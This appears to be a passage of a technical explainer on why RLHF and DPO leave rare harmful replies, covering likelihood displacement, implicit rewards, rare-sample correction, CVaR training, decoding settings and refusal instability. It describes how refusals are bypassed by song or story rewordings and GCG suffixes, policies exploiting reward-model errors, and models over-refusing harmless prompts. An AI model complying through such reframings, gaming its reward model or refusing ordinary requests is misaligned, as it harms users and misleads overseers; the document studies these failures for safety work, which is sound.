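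| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The idealised figures without the length adjustment look too high. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which shifts a pair by 7 nats at β = 1 and 0.7 nats at β = 10. Before preference training, Llama 2 7B and Tulu 2 7B each ranked about 42% of these pairs correctly. Shifts that small should seldom reorder whole replies, so accuracy seems unlikely to stay above 90% at every β.

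*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower ceiling. It applied the same formula to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.1 and preference pairs scored by a reward model. In 45.5% of pairs, the objective's optimum gave the rejected reply the higher probability. The reference model's log-probability gaps between paired replies had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, while the scores shifted those gaps by only 0.20 nats on average.

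The 0.20 figure depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which differed by only 0.02 points on average. If raters agreed 90% of the time, the shift would instead be 22 nats per pair. The optimum would then rank about 28% of pairs in the wrong order, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve. The true ceiling is therefore uncertain, but it is probably well below 100% for long replies at β = 0.1.

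Actual training also falls short of the ceiling. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data and tracked how each model ranked the two replies in 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when held-out loss reached its minimum. Most of the drop in loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

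Their Theorem 4.1 explains why the loss is a poor guide to rankings. If the reference model gives the rejected reply a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the preferred reply, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or lower. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.11 for a gap of 22 nats and to 0.007 for a gap of 50 nats. On the VPN pair the loss rose to 3.05, so training moved the policy further towards "You're welcome."

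All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the ones Chen and colleagues used are from 2024 or earlier. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training, but treats it as a guide to performance only while the policy is within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

### From low ranking accuracy to bad outputs

A model with 42% ranking accuracy does not necessarily write the worse reply more often than the better one.

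One factor is length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a whole reply. Annotators tend to prefer longer replies, so the preferred reply often has the lower probability, regardless of its quality. Adjusting for length raises the accuracies in the table from about 41% to about 54%, which is close to chance. But the adjusted figures don't describe sampling either, because decoding software doesn't draw replies from length-adjusted probabilities.

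Sampling also depends on the total probability of all the good replies and all the bad ones, not on single pairs. Suppose the earlier model, which complies 20% of the time, always complies in the same words but refuses in 1,000 equally likely ways. After perfect training with β = 1, the harmful reply has a probability of 3.3% and each refusal has just under 0.1%. The harmful reply is still more likely than any single refusal, so ranking accuracy is 0%, even though the policy refuses about 97% of the time.

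Even high ranking accuracy wouldn't guarantee good output. A policy could rank every test pair correctly and still put most of its probability on a kind of reply that appears in none of them. The replies in a preference dataset often come from other models, so the policy may be very unlikely to write either reply in a pair.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They compared it with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the trained model's reply to another model's. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still decreasing.

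Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 13.5% to 25.1%, although the optimum they calculated for that model ranked nearly half the pairs wrongly. A developer has to sample from a policy to find out how often it writes bad text.

### Likelihood displacement under DPO

DPO can also make bad replies more common in a way the tilting formula does not predict. Its loss for a pair of replies depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose both start at 40%, and training lowers the preferred reply to 4% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred reply is now four times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But the total probability of all other replies has grown from 20% to 95%, and the loss for this pair is the same whether those replies are good or bad.

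In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves while the preferred replies become less probable. They produced it in runs that each used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. These results are averages over ten runs with different prompts.

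The cause is how the model represents words. Each token has a vector, its unembedding, that the network uses to compute the token's probability. Training on a pair pushes the network's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what makes "No" negative. The tokens whose vectors align best with the difference gain the most probability, and they can mean the opposite of the preferred answer.

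For longer replies, similarity between the network's internal states matters too. If $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the states from which the network predicts token $k$ of the preferred and rejected replies, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred replies' probabilities. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the drops.

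Their safety experiment shows how much damage this can do. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two replies to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled the replies, and refusals counted as preferred. If both replies got the same label, a reward model called PairRM picked the better one. For more than 70% of prompts, both replies were refusals.

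DPO on these pairs lowered refusal rates, when it should have raised them. Gemma's rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Much of the probability that the preferred refusals lost went to harmful answers, which the labelling rule ranks below any refusal.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the preferred reply's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a modified loss that puts a lower bound on the preferred reply's probability.

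Displacement is often harmless. In some of Razin and colleagues' runs, "Yes" lost probability mainly to versions of the same word with different capitalization or spacing. DPO also often improves general instruction-following. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that a fall in the preferred reply's probability is ambiguous for this reason. The safety experiment covers only two small models and one benchmark, but it gives developers who use DPO to train refusals a reason to measure refusal rates directly. They can also avoid training on pairs in which both replies refuse.

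### A policy as its own reward model

For any policy $\pi$ trained from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, researchers call $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the implicit reward. It measures how much training has raised or lowered a reply's probability, not how probable the reply is. In the first example with β = 1, perfect training cuts compliance from 20% to 3.3%, so harmful replies get an implicit reward of −1.81. Refusals rise from 80% to 96.7% and get 0.19. The difference equals the 2-point gap in the reward model's scores, so the implicit reward ranks harmful replies below refusals even though the policy still writes harmful replies 3.3% of the time.

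In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case. They trained the small model Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. Yet the implicit-reward model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

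They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can score every correct reply at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct replies grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model gives a correct reply once in a billion samples and $\delta/\beta$ is 10, the trained model may still give one only about once in 45,000 samples.

However, implicit rewards are usually less reliable than ordinary reward models on new text. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models with the same data and loss. The implicit ones tended to do worse on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated replies, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies that mean the same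 thing. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Similarly, when DPO lowers the probability of a harmful reply, a paraphrase of that reply may stay as probable as before.

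## Why training seldom corrects replies it seldom samples

Reinforcement learning makes a bad reply rarer mainly by having the policy write it, scoring it and adjusting the weights. A reply that the policy almost never writes during training is almost never scored, so its probability can stay far above the ideal value given by the tilting formula, even if the reward model would have ranked it last.

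### The policy-gradient update

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The last factor is the change in weights that would make reply $y$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is often the average score of other replies to the same prompt. Training makes a reply more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

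Training can't average over every possible reply, so it estimates the update direction from the few it samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training therefore directly lowers the probability of a low-scored reply only if the policy writes it. As the policy improves, it writes such replies less often, so direct corrections become rarer. If a policy writes four replies to a harmful request and all four are refusals with the same score, each score equals its baseline and the update is zero, whatever other replies the policy might have written.

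One of their experiments gives a sense of scale. The standard methods trained on 20,000 prompts, drew four replies to each and went through the prompts four times, which makes 320,000 replies. Suppose that on every draw the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain kind of bad reply. The probability that it never appears in the run is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{320{,}000}\approx e^{-0.32}\approx 0.73$$

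A bad reply to one prompt is even easier to miss, because training samples only 16 replies to each prompt. If the policy writes that reply 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 samples will contain it.

The objective gives training little reason to look harder. Suppose each reply $y$ has its own adjustable number $z_y$, which sets its probability. The slope of the average score with respect to that number is

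$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A one-in-a-million reply that scores 10 points below average gives a slope of −0.00001. A mediocre reply that the policy writes 10% of the time and that scores 1 point below average gives a slope of −0.1, which is 10,000 times as steep.

### What happens to replies that training never draws

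A reply can lose probability without appearing in training. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one reply lowers the combined probability of the others. If training raises a good reply from 50% to 90% and keeps the other replies in the same proportions to each other, each of them falls to a fifth of its former probability. An unseen reply at one in a million falls to one in five million.

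This renormalisation can also raise the probability of the unseen bad reply. If training lowers a mediocre reply from 10% to 5%, every other reply, including the unseen one, becomes about 5.6% more probable. The unseen reply's own score does not affect the change in either case.

Generalisation usually helps more. The same network produces every reply, so lowering the probability of one insult tends to lower that of similar insults. This fits some preliminary tests in which Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from low scores. Penalising every reply scoring below −3 reduced replies scoring below −5 more than penalising only those below −5 did. Milder bad replies are sampled more often, so they lead to more corrections, and the researchers suspect that these carried over to the worst replies.

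Ordinary training does correct bad replies that are common enough to be sampled. In *Llama 2*, the answers that the reward model scored lowest gradually disappeared over successive versions of the chat model. But training may do much less to correct a harmful reply that is unlike those it has sampled, perhaps because the reply is in another language or takes the form of a story.

### RePULSe: a sampler that looks for low-scored text

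Zhao and colleagues designed a method called RePULSe to find low-scored replies before they become too rare to correct. It trains a second language model, the sampler, to write text that the reward model scores low but that the policy might plausibly write. The sampler's target is

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\,r(x,y)}$$

This is exponential tilting with the sign reversed, starting from the current policy instead of the reference model. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the target distribution is weighted towards low-scoring replies. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, and a bad reply has a probability of one in a million under the policy and scores 4 points below every other reply. Tilting multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of the target distribution.

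Sampling exactly from the target is impractical, so the sampler learns to approximate the target. The method then weights each reply to correct for the remaining mismatch. The target changes whenever the policy does, so the policy and the sampler train together. The researchers chose a training loss that rewards the sampler for covering many kinds of low-scored text, because a sampler that repeated one kind would leave the others uncorrected.

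Each training step combines the usual REINFORCE update on the policy's own replies with an update that lowers the policy's probability of writing the replies that the sampler found. The researchers had first tried a score-weighted update on the sampler's replies too, with those replies' average score as the baseline. That failed because most of the replies were bad and the update made the least bad of them more probable, so the policy soon learned to write bad text.

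The first test of RePULSe used a toy problem small enough to calculate the probability of bad output exactly. The small model DistilGPT2 had to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier served as the reward model. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. REINFORCE and PPO cut the probability of bad output quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended with a much lower probability. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who tracked only average reward would have missed this difference.

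Without a KL penalty, the toy policies ended up producing poor text, with phrases such as "member member", which the classifier rates as harmless. The researchers repeated the test with a strong penalty, which made the outputs much more varied ("college professor", for example). RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad output at a similar average return, meaning the score minus the KL penalty.

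Two larger experiments used ordinary chat models and a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts:

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum reply length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Counted as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
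| KL coefficient (β) | 0.2 | 2 |

The researchers picked the thresholds by reading outputs. Most replies that scored below the thresholds were egregiously bad. Higher thresholds would have caught more bad replies, but also many that were just irrelevant or nonsensical.

RePULSe draws two sets of replies for every policy update, one from the policy and one from the sampler. The researchers gave each method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates as the others. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad replies on new prompts. In the smaller setting, the advantage appeared only among policies tuned to write very few bad replies.

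The comparison included two simpler remedies. One subtracted an extra penalty from low scores, and the other looked for low-scored replies among the policy's own samples. Both give more weight to a bad reply when the policy samples one, but neither makes sampling one more likely. RePULSe's advantage over them suggests that the separate sampler matters.

RePULSe also seemed to help against deliberate attacks. For each of ten harmful prompts, the researchers used an automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to find a ten-token suffix that would push the model towards complying. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 replies fell below the threshold. Fewer attacks succeeded against the RePULSe policies, though ten prompts is a small sample.

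These results don't show that the method removes one-in-a-million failures from a realistic model. In the larger setting, the researchers tested each method on 10,000 replies from each of five training runs, or 50,000 in total, and a failure that rare would probably not appear among them. They also compared average returns over the worst 0.3% of replies in that setting and found similar results. That comparison is closer to the kind of failure the experiment could measure.

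Zhao and colleagues used small models and high KL penalties so that training would come close to finishing on a limited budget. With lower penalties, RePULSe could beat the standard methods when both made the same number of updates, but it fell far behind when the standard methods made twice as many. The researchers expect that RePULSe would still win at lower penalties with enough training, but they have not tested this. If a policy writes very few bad replies at the start, the sampler may also have little to learn from. A sampler built from a capable model would be harmful if someone leaked or stole it.

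The KL penalty also limits any such method, because a policy that writes fewer bad replies than the ideal policy gets a lower return.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Another approach keeps the policy's own samples but stops judging the policy by its average. The most common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance. For a score $R$ and a risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is the average over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes:

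$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\big|\;R\le q_\alpha\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score that separates the worst share from the rest. Suppose policy A writes ten equally likely replies, nine scoring 4 and one scoring −6, while all of policy B's replies score 2.8. Policy A has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.8. At $\alpha=0.2$, only the two worst replies count, so A gets (−6 + 4)/2 = −1 and B gets 2.8. Ordinary RLHF would prefer A, and CVaR training would prefer B. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

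*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) builds this into PPO by gradually restricting training to the lowest-scoring replies in each batch. Training starts with whole batches because the policy would otherwise have few successful replies to learn from. It then discards more of the better replies over time until only the worst $\alpha$ share remains.

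The 117-million-parameter GPT-2 was trained to continue the openings of film reviews, with higher scores for more positive continuations. On the most negative openings, the average score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures vary by 0.37 and 0.51 between training runs. Risk-averse training also produced less toxic text on two sets of toxic openings. With the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the score on the most negative openings rose from −1.51 with RLHF to −1.11 with risk-averse training, in a single run.

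The "worst cases" in these figures are difficult prompts. The results don't measure how the method affects a rare bad reply to an ordinary prompt, which a developer concerned with one-in-a-million failures would want to know.

Average return during training, with the KL penalty included, was slightly lower than with ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to discarding the high-return replies from each batch. The raw score was no lower, and they report that the risk-averse policies did better than the RLHF ones over all prompts. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. Stricter risk levels raised both the score and the perplexity.

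A developer who trains this way has to choose $\alpha$ in advance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. A small network converts the chosen $\alpha$ into weights for five sets of extra parameters, which together make the model about 1% larger. Stating the risk level in the prompt worked less well.

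Their method doesn't need to sort replies and discard the better ones. It uses an equivalent formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

A second network learns the threshold $\eta$, and only replies scoring below it incur a penalty. For policy A above, the best threshold is 4. One reply in ten scores 10 points below it, so the average shortfall across all replies is 1, and 4 − 1/0.2 = −1, as before.

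Liu and colleagues applied the formula separately to the replies to each prompt, which addresses the problem of rare bad replies more directly. Their main tests compared how harmful the policies' replies were, how positive their film reviews were and how toxic their text was. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of replies for the small model Pythia-70M. Higher scores are always better, and the 80% figure is fairly close to an ordinary average.

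| Training | Harm: worst 20% | Harm: worst 80% | Reviews: worst 20% | Reviews: worst 80% | Toxicity: worst 20% | Toxicity: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The fixed-α rows use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst replies in all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, where the scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so that drop is uncertain. The adjustable policy did about as well as the better fixed policy in every column.

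Most of these scores come from the same kind of model that supplied the reward, and Liu and colleagues note that a policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave broadly similar rankings. The researchers leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$ and warn that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious.

CVaR can also replace the average in a limit on harm. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then caps the average harm score. This cap lets many harmless replies offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the reference model, and can give extra weight to the most harmful replies.

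They tested this with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified 55% of replies as safe before reinforcement learning, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. Equal weights on the whole distribution gave 92%, so using the whole distribution rather than just its average did not help by itself. The CVaR version's worst replies had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher, and the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's replies higher for helpfulness.

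The same cost model had guided the training. GPT-4o-mini provided a more independent check, using HarmBench prompts that were not used in training. It judged the CVaR version's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Those figures varied by about 7 points between runs, so the check shows no clear advantage for the CVaR version.

CVaR training gives more weight to the bad replies a policy samples, but doesn't make the policy sample them more often. At $\alpha=0.1$, outcomes in the worst tenth count ten times as much as in an ordinary average. The one-in-a-million reply that scores 10 points below the rest then lowers the training objective by 0.0001 points instead of 0.00001, and a run of 320,000 samples still has a 73% chance of never including it. A much smaller $\alpha$ increases this effect but leaves fewer samples to learn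 from, since the method discards everything outside the tail.

### Prompts unlike those in training

Training can also miss a bad reply because it never includes the kind of prompt that leads to that reply. The reward model might score the reply low, but it never receives the reply during training. The policy's output on such prompts then depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning and on how well corrections from other prompts carry over.

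A bad reply may be common on a kind of prompt that training left out. For example, a policy might refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions almost every time, but comply 30% of the time when the user asks for them as a song. If training had included that prompt, a sample of 16 replies would have contained at least one bad reply about 99.7% of the time, and ordinary policy-gradient updates could have corrected the behavior. Sampling more replies to the existing prompts would help much less than adding prompts of the missing kind.

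The samples a developer draws to diagnose a bad output can also show whether missing training prompts caused it. If many samples are bad and the reward model ranks them correctly, the training prompts probably included nothing similar to the prompt being tested. If bad replies are very rare, the more likely cause is that training drew too few samples to include them.

Meta's testers found gaps of this kind while developing Llama 2. More than 350 people, including outside experts, tried to get unsafe replies from successive versions. *Llama 2* reports that early versions that refused a direct request often complied when it was reworded as a request for a song, story or poem, or framed in positive and empowering language. Meta used the results in further training. Over several rounds, the number of violating prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter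 model. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds. This is good evidence that training on a prompt corrects the model's replies to it, but weaker evidence about kinds of prompt that no tester tried.

The paper's most direct evidence is that fewer safety scores were near zero after Meta added adversarial prompts to the RLHF stage. A less direct hint comes from Meta's human evaluation, in which Falcon, a rival model, did particularly well on single questions but much worse in longer conversations. Meta's researchers thought this might be because Falcon's fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations.

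Meta also measured how the low-score tail changed with the amount of safety data. Its researchers trained six variants of the model, each on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples plus a different share, from none to all, of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the tail of very low scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The paper describes this as a test of the RLHF stage, but the researchers appear to have used ordinary fine-tuning, with two passes over the data. If so, the result shows the value of covering more risky prompts but provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning treats rare samples. The scores also came from Meta's own safety reward model, so any harmful text that it overrated would not have appeared in the tail.

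More safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests. When trained on all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

On some prompts, a policy writes so few good replies that reinforcement learning has few to reinforce. For such prompts, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, collected the safer replies, and fine-tuned the model to give them without the instruction. This raised the scores of replies that had scored very low, but it made some good replies vague and overcautious. Meta therefore kept a new reply only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

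## Decoding settings and rare replies across many samples

Developers can change how the decoding software samples tokens without retraining the policy. The same setting can make a low-scored reply impossible on one prompt and more common on another, because decoding settings don't use the reward model's score.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

At each step the policy gives every token $i$ a number $z_i$, called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities:

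$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the tokens already most probable, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together.

Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token:

$$y_t=\arg\max_i\,p_i$$

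This is what happens as $T$ approaches zero, so people often call it temperature 0.

Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list $V_p$, starting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It then rescales the tokens on the list and sets the rest to zero:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in V_p}p_j}\;\text{ if } i\in V_p,\qquad p'_i=0\;\text{ otherwise}$$

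A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. *Mood Matters* (2026) lists the settings developers recommend for their open models. Llama 3 and Olmo 3 use a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.9, and Qwen 2.5 uses 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

Suppose that after a harmful request the policy gives 5% probability to a token that opens a harmful answer and 95% to one that opens a refusal. The odds of the harmful opening are 1 to 19. A temperature of 0.5 squares these odds, giving 1 to 361, so the harmful opening falls to about 0.3%. A temperature of 1.5 changes the odds to about 1 to 7, or 12%. Top-p 0.9 removes the harmful opening, because the refusal token alone has more than 90% of the probability.

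Temperature and top-p also interact, because software commonly applies temperature first. At a temperature of 1.5, the refusal's probability drops to 88%, below the 90% cut-off of top-p 0.9, so top-p keeps both tokens and leaves the harmful opening at 12%.

Now suppose the harmful opening has a probability of 55% and the refusal 45%. Greedy decoding picks the harmful opening every time. A temperature of 0.5 raises its probability to 60%, and top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves it at 55%.

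Greedy decoding can pick a harmful opening even when most of the probability is on refusals. If the harmful opening has a probability of 30% and four refusal openings have 17.5% each, the policy refuses 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never under greedy decoding.

| Setting | Harmful 5%, refusal 95% | Harmful 55%, refusal 45% | Harmful 30%, four refusals at 17.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 12% | 53% | 26% |
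| Temperature 1 | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 | 0% | 55% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.3% | 60% | 42% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Low temperature therefore makes behaviour consistent, but not necessarily safe. Suppose that of 100 harmful prompts, 90 are like the first column and 10 are like the second. At a temperature of 1, the policy starts a harmful answer to 10 of them on average, and which ones varies from run to run. Under greedy decoding it also starts 10 harmful answers, always to the same 10 prompts. At a temperature of 0.5, the average falls to about 6.

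### One token at a time

The policy generates the first token before the rest of the reply exists, so an early token can lead to text that the reward model would score low, even if every later token is likely given the text before it.

Lowering the temperature or top-p makes a rare harmful opening rarer, but it can also make the policy more likely to finish a harmful answer once it has begun. Suppose that after a harmful opening the policy still has a 10% chance of switching to a refusal. A temperature of 0.5 cuts that chance to 1.2%, and a top-p of 0.9 removes it.

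For the same reason, greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable reply. Suppose a model starts its reply with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. Opening A leads to ten equally likely replies, while B always leads to the same one. The most probable reply starts with B, at 40%, against 6% for each of the others. Greedy decoding still starts with A, and a temperature of 0.5 raises A's share to 69%. If the replies that start with A score low and the one that starts with B scores high, lowering the temperature produces more low-scored text.

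A reply's opening matters even more because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and its base at every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

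*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly change the probabilities of the tokens that start a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, even the base model can predict how it will continue, so the later tokens produce only small gradients.

Training can also change tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference pairs in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout replies to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. A large divergence shows only that training changed the later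 tokens, so whether the replies are safe has to be tested separately.

The network may also hold information that its output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as a reply gets longer. The signal was strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the internal state there, but much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the reply. A network can therefore represent a reply as harmful and still give the next harmful token a high probability.

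### How refusals change with temperature

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how often models treat the same prompt differently. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They answered every request under 20 configurations, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

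A prompt "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label. For each temperature, the table gives the share of prompts that flipped across their five replies.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
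| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The share of replies that fully complied was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0%, even though there were more flips. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may produce less coherent replies that fail to engage with the request, so the low figure may not reflect better safety.

Many flips were also mild. On average across all 20 configurations, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partly compliant replies as refusals. The instability was concentrated in requests where the right answer is least clear. For 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text, no single label covered at least 80% of the replies. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable.

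Flips occurred even at temperature 0 because greedy decoding, which should give the same reply each time, often didn't. Llama's five replies were identical, character for character, on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5's on only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. If two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the reply.

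The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adds noise. When all five greedy replies to a prompt were identical, it still gave them mixed labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, because this check can't detect judge errors on replies that differ. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models.

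All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. Five replies per temperature will also usually miss rare problems. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, five samples have a 23% chance of including a compliant reply. If it complies once in 1,000 replies, the chance is 0.5%.

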